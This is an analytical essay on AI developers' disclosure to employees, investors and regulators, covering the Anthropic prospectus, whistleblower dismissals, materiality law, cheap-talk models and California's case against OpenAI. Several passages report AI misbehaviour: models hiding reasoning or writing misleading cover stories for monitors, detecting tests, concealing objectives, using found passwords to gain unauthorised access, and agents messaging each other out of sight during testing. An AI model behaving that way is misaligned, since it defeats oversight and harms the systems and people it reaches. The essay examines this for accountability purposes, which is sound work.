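On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers replied that OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety, and that the firings had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

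Korbak had been a contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email after an IT error gave her access, and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Koch and two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

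Even if the researchers are right, California's whistleblower law might not protect them. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so a conversation with its staff isn't a protected disclosure. That is a serious gap, because reviewers depend on such conversations to test what a company tells them. Before each review, the company and the reviewer should agree in writing on what the reviewer's contacts at the company may share. Employees would then have clear rules, and investigators could later check whether they had followed them.

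Outsiders also can't tell why OpenAI fired a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that when almost nobody can prove retaliation, the remaining employees learn to keep quiet. This can happen even when a dismissal is justified, so a company has its own reason to let someone independent examine the evidence.

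### What employees have told the public

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the signatory list made that day had 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later reached nearly 1,400.

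Company leaders signed the statement too, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but if people hesitate to put their names to a statement their bosses support, they will probably hesitate more to make a complaint their bosses dislike.

The 70 public comments revealed more than the statement did. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month, which Anthropic had already documented in detail. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that laboratories seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks", which companies don't say in their safety frameworks. This is one engineer's impression, but a reviewer could test it by asking for safety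 budgets and examples of work that managers cut short. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more transparency about training and internal deployment, arguing that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible without it.

Two resignations from Anthropic also attracted wide attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February, warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). The warning was too general to reveal much about Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned on September 8, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

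Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no shares to protect. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, and said people used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing on. He also said that models detect when researchers are testing them, which developers had already reported. His account is therefore better evidence of the pressure inside the company than of any particular failure.

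The most informative statement came from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). His personal guess put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, though he judged the risk from current models to be low. The August risk report assessed the models of the time, so a reader could easily have missed that the company had no plan for much more capable ones.

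In November, more than two dozen people described disputes over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful models safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI had already published that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, but the disagreement among staff was new to the public.

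Readers can't question anonymous sources or see the test results behind their fears, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' employees. In response to their account, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. A periodic risk report could disclose delays like that one, along with the main arguments staff made for and against releasing a model.

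### Access, leaks and false claims

The objection to telling employees more is that any of them could leak what they learn. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 4% with 40 people and about 34% with Northfield's 410. Wider access also gives spies and thieves more people to bribe or deceive. OpenAI defended the October dismissals partly on this ground, saying that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

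A false statement is also more likely to be caught when more people read it. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing an error and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about a third with 40 readers and 98% with 410. These chances aren't independent, since people who lack the relevant knowledge won't notice the error however many of them read it, and one frightening dismissal can make everyone less likely to speak up.

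Evidence from other industries supports the case for involving employees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases that named the employee, the employee reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

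Employees don't need most of the secrets a thief would want in order to challenge a false claim. Northfield can restrict the weights, training methods and unfixed security flaws to a small group and still let all 410 people with access to N4 read a draft of each safety report a week before publication. They could send corrections, anonymously if they wished, to a reviewer outside the team that wrote the report. A leak of the draft would only let the public read it a few days early.

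## Informing investors and other funders

Unlike employees, most funders can't compare a developer's safety claims with its day-to-day work. But they can refuse to pay for the next model, so developers have good reason to answer their questions. What a funder learns depends largely on what information it can negotiate to receive.

### Four kinds of funder

| Funder | What it can ask for | Who else sees the answer | Influence |
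|---|---|---|---|
| Private investor | Anything it can negotiate before paying, such as forecasts or a demonstration of an unreleased model | Usually nobody, under a confidentiality agreement | Board seats, vetoes, later payments that depend on results |
| Public shareholder | The published filings, plus a limited right to inspect company records | Everyone, for the filings | Voting, suing or selling the shares |
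| Philanthropic donor | Whatever the grant agreement requires, often progress reports and accounts of spending | Depends on the agreement | Sometimes a board seat; the power not to renew |
| Government funder | Test results, security checks, audits of spending | Officials, sometimes only those with security clearance | Cancelling the contract, or using its other powers against the developer |

Even an investor with a large stake can learn of major decisions late. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, only minutes before it told the public. Microsoft had little formal right to advance notice, but its money and computing capacity gave it influence. It offered jobs to Altman and the staff, Altman returned within days, and Microsoft got a nonvoting seat on the board.

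Donors own no shares, so they can judge a project by its public benefit alone. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the grantmaker's executive director joined OpenAI's board, where he could see confidential plans and vote on them. Donors lose much of this power once a developer needs billions of dollars that they can't supply.

Government money can come with demands that have little to do with safety. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, whereas a private investor who disliked the company's policy could only have sold its stake. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports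 that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

Private funding also lets a developer put off reporting to the public. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google and Facebook eventually grew too big to stay private under the rules at the time. Congress weakened those rules in 2012, and large companies can now raise what they need through vehicles that pool private investors' money.

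### What changes when a company goes public

In US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to a decision. Under a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, material information must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. A company can generally withhold a material fact until a rule requires it to report that fact, or until silence would make one of its earlier statements misleading.

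To sell shares to the public, a company first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the company's accounts, business, leaders and risks. The "risk factors" section must cover the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. The form has no section for public safety, so a danger to the public belongs on the form only if it also threatens the investment.

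The law limits promotion during an offering so that investors rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June 2026 in two short paragraphs, without a price or a number of shares. When it filed publicly on October 26, Anthropic (2026) added little more than the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and the banks' contact details. Because of these limits, Google had to add an interview with its founders to its prospectus in 2004, after *Playboy* published the interview just before the company's offering.

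Companies that are going public may keep publishing the factual information they normally give customers, though a cautious lawyer might tell a chief executive to say nothing about progress or danger for months. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, with an assessment of its risks, between the October filing and the first day of trading on November 19. Companies move much of their promotion into the prospectus. In its introduction, Anthropic suggests that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

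SEC staff can ask a company to change its filing, but they don't test models. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The staff had Anthropic's draft for almost five months, while the public had 24 days to read the filing before trading began. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so readers should then learn whether the staff questioned the safety passages.

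Once listed, a company publishes risk factors and audited accounts every year, shorter reports in between, and prompt notices of certain major events, including material cyber incidents. It generally can't share material information privately with a shareholder unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. Officials and outside reviewers can still receive confidential evidence, but they can't lawfully trade on it. The yearly reports may become more useful to safety researchers than the prospectus, because researchers can compare them to see which warnings the company has changed.

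### A 2% chance of losing $10 billion

Suppose Northfield AI is a public company worth $200 billion. Its engineers find a gap in the monitoring of N4 and estimate a 2% chance that N4 will use the gap to break into customers' systems within a year. A break-in would cost Northfield $10 billion in compensation, fines and lost sales.

Expected loss = 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million, or 0.1% of the company's value.

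On a $100 share, that is 10 cents, which is less than the price might move in an ordinary morning. Northfield's lawyers could conclude that investors don't need to know.

The calculation leaves out any harm that Northfield doesn't pay for. If the victims lost $60 billion and recovered $8 billion, the other $52 billion wouldn't count. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless would also be an expected loss of $200 million, whether the disaster killed a hundred people or a million.

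Human extinction is the risk that matters most to the public, but knowing about it barely helps investors choose between shares. An investor would lose everything whether they held shares in Northfield or in a railway, so the danger gives them no financial reason to prefer the railway.

Courts consider all the facts when deciding whether information is material. For an uncertain event, the Supreme Court told them in 1988 to weigh its probability against its magnitude as part of that judgement. In 1999 SEC staff warned against relying only on a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit, because a small error can matter if it hides a crime or turns a loss into a profit. In 2011 the Court considered Matrixx, a drug company that had received a few reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, whose brand brought in about 70% of the company's sales. The justices unanimously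 held that the reports could be material even though there were too few to be statistically significant.

Northfield's monitoring gap could be material for similar reasons. Half its revenue might come from banks that chose it because it promised to monitor every session. The 2% is only the engineers' estimate, and investors might care more that managers had known about the gap for six months. A $10 billion bill could also put Northfield in breach of its loans. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere.

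Other safety problems would probably fall outside the duty, however carefully a court weighed them. Northfield saved money when experts' share of reviews fell from 58% to 34%, and the change would look like higher productivity in its accounts. A company's size also matters, because a $10 billion loss is 5% of Northfield's value but only 0.25% of a $4 trillion company's. The largest developers therefore have the least reason to tell investors about the same accident.

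Strauss and colleagues argue for a lower materiality threshold, so that companies would immediately disclose more AI risk events. Some investors, such as pension funds that also own shares in banks and power companies, have reason to want this because they would bear part of the losses that Northfield escaped.

### Anthropic's warnings

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, which would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. But length is a poor measure of candour. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words in its filing, by Mills' count, and Meta used 15,600.

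The table lists four of the warnings, taken from the accounts by Nolan and ABC News, with a question an investor might ask about each.

| Subject | Anthropic's warning | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | How likely do Anthropic's leaders think this is? |
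| Safety research | Its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or the training of future models | How much of this work does a person check? |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Which tests no longer work, and what has replaced them? |
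| Insurance | No single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident | How much cover does Anthropic have, and who would pay the rest? |

The second and third warnings are more worrying together, because Anthropic is relying on models for research into making models safe while it may be getting worse at telling whether it can trust them. The Northfield calculation left open who would pay for a catastrophe. The insurance warning implies that the victims and taxpayers will, if neither the company nor its insurers can.

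Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

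### Candour or legal protection?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning". The best evidence for this is Anthropic's admission that people have already got around its safeguards, where a more guarded company might have written only that they could. Anthropic also concedes, while seeking investors' money, that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges the same document much less favourably. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's sentence about the risk does begin "Concerns have been raised", so a reader can't tell whether the company's leaders share those concerns.

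Dario Amodei has been much plainer elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it.

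Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably object to including those figures. A personal guess about extinction is hard to defend as a corporate statement, and investors can't use it to choose between shares. Warnings also help protect a company if investors sue, which encourages lawyers to list every danger without estimating its probability.

But the chief executive's beliefs can affect revenue long before any catastrophe. A chief executive who thinks the danger is at least 10% might delay a profitable model, and shareholders would want to know that. On this point Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger than the lawyers' defence. Anthropic could have said, without giving figures, that its leaders consider extinction a serious possibility and might give up revenue to make it less likely.

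Mowshowitz's reading also shows that the public can learn a good deal about a company's goals from a document for investors. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails, and that it won't slow down on its own. Most readers would get less direct answers about strategy from a system card.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

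SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its prospectus in May 2026. Its 38 pages of risk factors cover rockets and satellites as well as AI, so it and Anthropic probably differ more in their attention to AI than the page counts suggest. One passage warns about the "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and other features designed to give less restrained answers. This warning is narrower than Anthropic's, but investors can more easily connect it to lost customers, fines or lawsuits. Mills says Anthropic is the first company in modern history to take its risk factors to "such existential extremes".

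OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June and hadn't decided when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Because the draft is confidential, investors can't compare it with Anthropic's prospectus. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, they should check whether it is equally open about how hard its models are to monitor and about the Hugging Face attack.

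Inconsistent disclosure is a wider problem. In December 2025, a committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors discussed a draft recommendation for official guidance on AI disclosures, on the grounds that companies' reports were too inconsistent to compare (described in The D&O Diary, 2025). Through such guidance, the SEC could at least ask every developer the same few questions.

### What shareholders can do about it

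Buying shares gives investors who take Anthropic's warnings seriously little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's rules only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. The Associated Press put the company's value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost around $175 billion, though voting power doesn't exactly follow value. Mowshowitz adds that the founders hold a special share and, together with employees, can overrule the trust.

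SpaceX's shareholders have even less say over its leader, because Elon Musk's shares carry ten votes each and the company states that he will control the outcome of shareholder votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission. This status makes a costly delay easier to defend, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that it may also lead some investors to value the shares less.

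Weak voting rights help safety in one way, since impatient shareholders can't easily replace directors who postpone a release, but shareholders can still apply pressure. If OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe" on its quarterly calls, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. A fall in the share price would also affect employees who own shares.

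Sharma suggests that investors ask who can pause a release, who can override the pause, and what happens to managers who ignore it. He also wants finance chiefs to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and $131 billion on hand before the offering. If a 90-day delay cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of the money it had on hand.

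Anthropic can therefore afford a pause today, but may find one harder in a few years because it has promised to buy so much computing power. Mills puts these commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, found nearly $900 billion of spending commitments in the footnotes of an amended filing, most of them stretching into the 2030s. Scherer also objected that the 2026 results were unaudited, though this is normal in a prospectus for results covering part of a year. The size of the commitments is still a good reason to ask for Sharma's calculation every year.

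### What Partnership on AI would add

Partnership on AI's draft recommendations of July 2026 cover some of what securities law leaves out. They distinguish financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. At 0.1% of the company's value, Northfield's monitoring gap might not be financially material. To judge its impact materiality, the company would consider how many people a break-in could harm, how badly, and whether the damage could be repaired. On that basis, the gap would probably deserve disclosure even if it didn't affect the share price.

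Partnership on AI arranges the information under four headings: governance, strategy, management of risks and opportunities, and metrics and targets. Some of its questions would make good additions to Anthropic's next filing:

- Which directors are responsible for overseeing AI, and what information reaches them?
- What level of risk triggers the board's attention or a public announcement?
- How much revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as defence or critical infrastructure?
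- Who pays under the company's contracts if a model causes harm?
- Do executives lose pay when the company breaks its AI commitments?

The draft also warns that numbers may not be material on their own. Northfield could report that its monitor caught 393 of 400 attempts to evade it, but an investor would also need to know that two of the gaps that let the other seven through were still open, or that the test was much easier than real use.

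Partnership on AI argues that companies don't need a new reporting standard, only guidance on applying existing ones to AI. This makes the recommendations easier to adopt, since companies already have staff who write such reports. It also limits what the recommendations can achieve, because companies would keep using the definition of materiality that already applies to them. For an American developer's SEC filings, that is financial materiality. European sustainability rules require companies to consider both financial and impact materiality, but they have no separate standard for AI, so a company would report on AI as its own topic only if it decided that AI deserved one.

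The questions are also broad enough to apply to a bank that uses a chatbot, so a frontier developer could answer all of them without mentioning a model like N4. Its investors should ask for three more numbers: the share of safety research that people check, the number of serious incidents involving internal models, and the cost of a 90-day pause. The first two would also give the public yearly figures to compare with the developer's risk reports.

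## When statements to different audiences conflict

A developer raising money wants investors to believe its next model will be powerful. It may also want regulators to believe the model is harmless, because they could restrict a dangerous one. If it speaks to each group in private, it can tell them what it wants them to believe.

### A model of two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled this problem mathematically. A sender knows which of two states is true and makes a claim to two audiences that don't know. Each audience then chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. Claims are "cheap talk", meaning that making one doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked. So the sender can lie, unlike the companies in Grossman's and Milgrom's model of silence.

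Suppose Northfield AI has trained a new model, N5, and only its staff know whether it is powerful or weak. The table shows how much Northfield gains or loses when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| True state | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 is powerful | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| N5 is weak | −2 | 3 | 1 |

In a private meeting with investors, Northfield says that N5 is powerful whether or not it is, because admitting that N5 is weak would leave it 2 worse off. Trusting investors will therefore sometimes believe a lie, and investors who understand Northfield's incentives will ignore the claim. Regulators have the opposite problem, because Northfield always tells them in private that N5 is weak.

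If Northfield has to make one statement to both audiences, it gains 3 − 2 = 1 from telling the truth when N5 is powerful and −2 + 3 = 1 when N5 is weak. It gains 0 from a lie that both audiences believe. Northfield therefore tells the truth in both states, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline", because each audience keeps the sender honest with the other.

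The result holds only if what Northfield gains or loses when people think N5 is powerful depends on whether it really is. Northfield might have more use for investors' money if N5 is powerful, and might be less able to afford heavy regulation if N5 is weak. If being thought powerful always gained Northfield 3 with investors and lost it 2 with regulators, it would announce that N5 was powerful whether or not it was. That seems a realistic danger just before a share sale, when investors' opinion may matter more than anything else.

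Having to speak publicly can also keep a company from being honest when it could have been honest in private. Suppose regulators offer Northfield something useful whether N5 is powerful or weak, such as help against foreign spies if it is powerful and lighter supervision if it is weak.

| True state | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 is powerful | 3 | 1 | 4 |
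| N5 is weak | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Northfield would now tell regulators the truth in private, because it gains 1 from doing so in both states. In public, it would lie about a weak N5 to keep its investors, so regulators could learn nothing from the announcement. This is a good argument for confidential channels such as California's quarterly summaries, if companies do gain by being honest with officials.

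In this model, a speaker who has an incentive to tell the truth to each audience separately also has an incentive to tell it to both together. This result doesn't always hold when there are three possible states. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found cases where the speaker can convey information to the audiences in private but can't make any credible public statement.

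Northfield might also prefer to say nothing. If, in the first table, investors fund a developer unless they learn its model is weak, and regulators leave it alone unless they learn its model is powerful, Northfield gets 3 in both states by staying silent, compared with 1 by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who wants to keep both candidates for a single promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other candidate leaves, but if the boss says nothing, both may stay, hoping to get it. A rule that forces a company to speak publicly can therefore be useful even if nobody can check the statement.

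*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, tested similar games in a laboratory. Players passed on more information when the theory predicted that honest communication was possible, and adding a second audience changed what senders told the first. The experiment supports the general idea, but its players, unlike AI companies, did not have to consider their reputations, legal risks or billion-dollar share sales.

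### How to find a contradiction

Unlike the two audiences in the model, real audiences can compare what they have been told. The best way to find conflicts is to choose one narrow subject, collect everything a company has told anyone about it, and record the date, audience, AI model and exact claim for each statement.

Most apparent conflicts have an innocent explanation. Northfield could truthfully report that experts reviewed 58% of changes to its training code in one quarter and 34% in the next. It could also truthfully tell customers that N5 refuses to help hackers and tell officials that N5 is excellent at hacking, if the first claim is about the product and the second is about the model without safeguards. A short public summary can omit details in a confidential report without contradicting it, but the omission is misleading if those details would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.

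The best source depends on the question. System cards give figures for a named model, and lawyers check company filings line by line. Testimony lets a questioner ask what "adequate monitoring" means. Outside tests can show that a claim is false, but not whether the company knew. For that, investigators usually need internal documents, such as an engineer's warning that a manager read the day before an announcement.

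Private access also helps reviewers catch subtler problems. For example, METR found that the speed-up estimates in the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in detail, in a way that favoured the company.

### OpenAI on control of its agents

OpenAI's statements about how well it controls AI agents during testing are worth comparing across audiences. California sued the company on November 16, 2026, and some of the evidence comes from the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A complaint is one side's case, and no court has ruled on these claims.

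| Audience | OpenAI's statement | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and the public, before the Hugging Face attack | Tests took place under strict control and constant oversight, in California's paraphrase | The claim to check |
| The public, July 21 | Its own security team found the activity | Left out the earlier warnings |
| The public, August 26 | Staff had missed the significance of signs in May, June and early July | Corrects the July statement |
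| EU AI Office | A report on the Hugging Face attack but not on two other incidents, according to Euractiv | Narrower, possibly because of what the law requires |
| California's Attorney General, by November | It had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Hard to reconcile with the early assurances |
| Journalists, November 16 | Every major AI laboratory has identified this challenge | Compatible with the 80 incidents, but doesn't explain the assurances |

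The real contradiction is between OpenAI's early assurances and its later admissions. The figure of 80 is less informative than it looks, because readers don't know how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. OpenAI's own August report is better evidence against "constant oversight". Staff let a test continue after an alert, then resumed testing without realising that the agents were sending one another messages. If California has described OpenAI's assurances accurately, they were wrong.

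OpenAI called the July statement preliminary and later corrected it, so the statement is better evidence that OpenAI was poorly informed than that it was deceptive. Europe and California may have received different information only because they asked for different things. The public can't tell, because the European report is confidential.

In their complaint, California's lawyers write that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI told the public that its own tool raised an alert on July 19 and that its staff then warned Hugging Face. Either OpenAI has given two conflicting accounts or the state has paraphrased OpenAI inaccurately, and the original correspondence should show which.

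The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for documents in late September. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged "constructively" and would continue to share information (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). A judge can compare those statements with the documents OpenAI handed over.

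OpenAI has also changed its position on California's law, which is different from telling two audiences conflicting things. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it wanted the law strengthened. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors, so people can doubt the company's motives.

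The comparison lacks OpenAI's statements to investors, because its draft prospectus is still confidential.

### The Midas Project's allegations

A company can also contradict itself by publishing a safety framework and then not following it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of this several times. Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, an outsider can look for violations by comparing a company's framework with its system cards.

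The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't applied them.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model had high hacking ability "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that it judged this model to lack the second ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

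Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous. OpenAI may have intended the wording to be read this way, but the timing weakens its defence. A company should resolve ambiguities before it has a model to release, when it has less reason to prefer the convenient answer.

The second accusation is easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for a June preview of GPT-5.6, its July release or September's GPT-6 Astra.

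OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The system cards reported results under the Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, since readers could translate one scale into the other if OpenAI explained how. It doesn't work for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

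If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, it would have to show that its system cards adequately summarised those assessments, as SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, it would have to explain how it followed its framework. A one-page table in each system card would have avoided the dispute.

Neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. When the state sued in November, the title page of its complaint cited unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Those laws have the advantage of letting a court order OpenAI to change how it runs tests, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its own framework.

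### Penalties for false statements

Several American laws punish false claims about AI safety, but most of them protect one audience.

| Law | Statements covered | What the accuser must show | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Claims to anyone about catastrophic risk or its management; large developers' claims about following their frameworks | The claim was materially false or misleading | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
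| Federal consumer protection law | Claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers | The claim mattered to consumers; intent is unnecessary | An order to stop, and usually fines only for breaking the order |
| California's unfair competition law | Business practices likely to deceive the public | Deception was likely; intent is unnecessary | Court orders and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Securities fraud law | Claims connected with buying or selling securities | The claim was material, and the speaker knew it was false or was reckless | Damages, fines and sometimes prosecution |
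| Federal false-statement law | Claims to federal officials | The speaker lied knowingly about something material | Fines and up to five years in prison |

SB 53 fits the two-audience problem best because it covers what a developer tells investors, officials and the public. But according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its ban on false claims about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, while the fine applies only to large ones. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore break the ban without facing that fine.

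The fine is also small compared with what a lie can be worth. In the first Northfield example, a weak company avoids a loss of 2 points by lying to investors. If each point is worth $100 million, the lie saves $200 million, and even the certainty of a single $1 million fine would not deter the company. The penalty of $2,500 per violation could be the larger threat, because a court decides how to count violations, and 400 of them would equal the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

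Securities law applies to private companies too, so a developer can commit fraud by misleading one investor in a confidential meeting. After a public offering, buyers can sue the company over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company knew it was false. Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could use fraud and securities laws against a company that knowingly or recklessly allowed an AI system to commit a crime.

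Consumer law has been the main tool so far. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. A group of states brought a similar case on October 14 over claims about the chatbot's safety for users, including children.

That same day, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. With both marketing and incident records, the agency can compare what the companies told customers with what their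 staff knew.

On October 26, the day Anthropic publicly filed for its share offering, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. It also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

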